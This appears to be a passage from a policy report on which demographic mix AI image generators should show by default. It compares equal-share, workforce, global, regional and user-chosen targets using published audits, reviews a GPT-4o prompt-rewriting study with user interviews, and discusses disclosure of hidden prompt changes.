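People who want less skew disagree about which demographic mix the images should show. The main candidates are equal shares for each group, the mix in the actual workforce, the mix in the world's population, the mix in the user's region, and whatever mix the user chooses. Software developers are a useful example of how much these can differ, because the 2022 audit by Bianchi and colleagues included a US workforce figure for them.

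| Source of the mix | White share of software developers | White people in 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of seven racial groups | 14% | 3 |
| Equal shares of white, Black and Asian people | 33% | 7 |
| US workforce, 2021 | 56% | 11 |
| World's population | Roughly 10% to 17% | 2 or 3 |
| Stable Diffusion's actual output in the audit | About 99% | 20 |

(The world figure is a rough estimate that depends on who counts as white.)

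A regional target could produce nearly 20 white developers for a user in Reykjavik and nearly none for one in Tokyo. But every other target in the table calls for far fewer white developers than Stable Diffusion produced, so people who disagree about the right mix can still agree that the default is wrong. For gender, the choice of target sometimes hardly matters. Women are 48% of US scientists, so a target of equal shares is almost the same as one based on the workforce, and four versions of Stable Diffusion missed both by at least 30 percentage points.

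One possible target is an equal share for each group. The word "doctor" doesn't specify gender or race, and an even split avoids repeating past hiring patterns in the images. ITI-GEN, the learned-token method, uses this target by sampling every category with equal probability. Equal shares work badly when groups differ greatly in size. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, ChatGPT chose same-sex couples half of the time, far above their share of real couples. The study concludes in one case that equal representation "seems not justified based on the statistics", and that one image in four is already too many. Raza and colleagues also warn that corrective prompts risk "unrealistic distributions". For race, the target depends on which groups are listed. In the table, the white share falls from 33% to 14% when the list grows from three groups to seven.

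One option is to match the actual workforce, which makes sense for a user who wants a picture of a typical hospital. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier* appeals to statistics, which points toward this option. The objection is that today's workforce partly reflects who could get into a profession in the past. A generator that matched it would keep showing 82% of social workers as women and help make that look natural. It also isn't clear why a user in Lagos should get the US workforce.

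Workforce figures are also easy to confuse with the mix in web photographs. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* reports that women made up 40.8% of the doctors in a sample of Stable Diffusion's training images. That share depends on which pictures people post and how they caption them, not just on who practises medicine.

**The world's population.** In 2022, OpenAI said it aimed for DALL-E 2's images to reflect the world's population. There is no obvious reason for a product with users in most countries to treat one country's people as the norm. But almost no real hospital has a staff that matches the global mix. Applying that mix literally to age would also be absurd, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

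By 2025, OpenAI's eventual goal had become for plain prompts to produce results "more localized" to the user. Local results would look familiar to more people than a global mix. But the system would have to guess the intended setting from the user's location, and a designer in Oslo may be making a leaflet for a clinic in Nairobi. Local minorities would also appear rarely. If a group makes up 5% of a region and the images match that share, 81% of four-image batches would include nobody from that group.

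One option is to let users choose the mix, since they know what a picture is for. A hospital's recruitment ad may need a different mix of nurses from a film set in a hospital in 1950. OpenAI points to personalization settings and explicit prompts as ways to control the result, and the DiffusionWorldViewer tool lets users select the mix directly. Settings can change the default, but the software still needs one when someone types only "a doctor".

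OpenAI's position in 2025 combined several of these. It wrote that there is no single "correct" balance, and that its choices might not match the population of any particular region. It wanted the model to fill in missing details with "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of always using the most common group. This standard is weaker than any of the numerical targets, since it rules out 20 male doctors in 20 images but doesn't set a number. It's probably the easiest standard to defend for a default, because nearly all of the targets imply it for most occupations, but it doesn't give a developer who samples modifiers any probabilities to use.

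### Variety within one image and across many

None of these targets determines how people are distributed across images. Suppose a generator makes 20 images of five-person teams, and half of the 100 people are women. Every team could be mixed, or ten could be all women and ten all men. If the generator chose each person's gender independently with even odds, about 6% of the teams would have a single gender.

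Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 for the Brookings Institution. They looked for variety within each image when it showed a group, and across the whole collection when each image showed one person. Adding "diverse and representative" to prompts broadened the results, but they saw the need to add it as evidence of the underlying problem.

They also argue against maximizing diversity every time. A realistic "street scene in Reykjavik" should show the ethnic mix typical of Reykjavik, and likewise for Tokyo. This is a better case for local realism than OpenAI's because the prompt names the place, so the software doesn't have to guess it. A set of accurate images may therefore have little racial variety, within each picture or across them.

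### What people preferred

If users disliked the default images, their preferences might help settle the dispute. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested a correction and then asked people about the results. They wrote 100 short prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives, such as "a photo of a French person". DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four images per prompt, for 1,200 in total.

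GPT-4o then checked the images against a list of 9 to 12 possible stereotypes about features such as gender, clothing, background and pose. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of listed stereotypes it found, from 0 to 1. Next, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to counter those stereotypes. For example, "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a prompt for a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city. The generators made new images from these prompts, and GPT-4o scored them the same way.

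| Prompts | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Occupations | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Adjectives | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The improvement is large, but the same model found the stereotypes, wrote the new prompts and graded the results. Two of the researchers checked 90 sets of images and agreed with about 88% of the model's labels, which makes the grading more credible. The index still measures demographic skew poorly because it also counts clothes, props and scenery. The rewritten prompt for "a dietitian" still produced only women, though in more public settings, and the one for "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, at a concert instead of in a studio.

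Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the US, of whom nine were Black, six Asian and two white. Each person compared the original and new images for nine prompts, without knowing that the images were AI-generated. They preferred the new images in 72 of the 153 comparisons (47%) and the originals in 66 (43%), with no clear winner in the other 15 (10%). With so few people, this result is indistinguishable from an even split.

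The study doesn't break down its results by prompt, so it can't show for which subjects people most often preferred the original images. The interviews suggest that familiarity was one reason for preferring them. One participant expected a Bangladeshi person to have facial hair and dark skin, and another pictured a French person near a small café or the Eiffel Tower. Participants often chose images that seemed relatable, suited the context or looked attractive, even when they fitted the prompt less accurately. But one participant found that conventional images of "a beautiful person" matched their expectations and still preferred the more diverse set.

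People who voted for the original images may have had reasons other than opposition to diversity, because the new prompts often also changed the setting and the number of people. One turned "a CEO" into a group around a conference table, which someone who wanted a portrait could reasonably dislike.

The interviews also suggest a possible problem with leaving the mix to users. Participants rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity when they described what they expected to see. If that is typical, many people would never use a setting to control the mix and would see the developer's default.

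### A wrong default and a hidden change

Critics of these systems often complain both that the mix of people is wrong and that the company changed it without telling anyone. Either complaint can be true without the other. Stable Diffusion depicted software developers as nearly all white with no hidden step. Users would have had grounds to object to OpenAI secretly adding words to DALL-E 2 prompts even if everyone had liked the resulting mix. Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers would have been wrong even with a full explanation beside each one.

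On paper, the executive order treats the two differently. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company could presumably keep varying the demographics of the doctors in its images if it published the instruction to do so. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so disclosure wouldn't excuse a false answer to a factual request.

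The documents that the budget office requires go to the agency, and they include system prompts only if the agency asks for extra information. A civil servant who uses the chatbot may never see these documents. The order's phrase "readily accessible to the end user" suggests something closer to a notice in the product.

The possible contents of such a notice depend on the method. If a language model rewrites the prompt, the company can display the new version next to the picture. If the software samples modifiers, users could see from a published list of terms and odds which words might be added, but they would need a label on each image to know which word was chosen. If the company has retrained the model, there is no added wording to show, and the most useful disclosure is a table of who appears in images from common plain prompts. OpenAI's 2025 figures were a summary of that kind, but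 did not include results for individual prompts.
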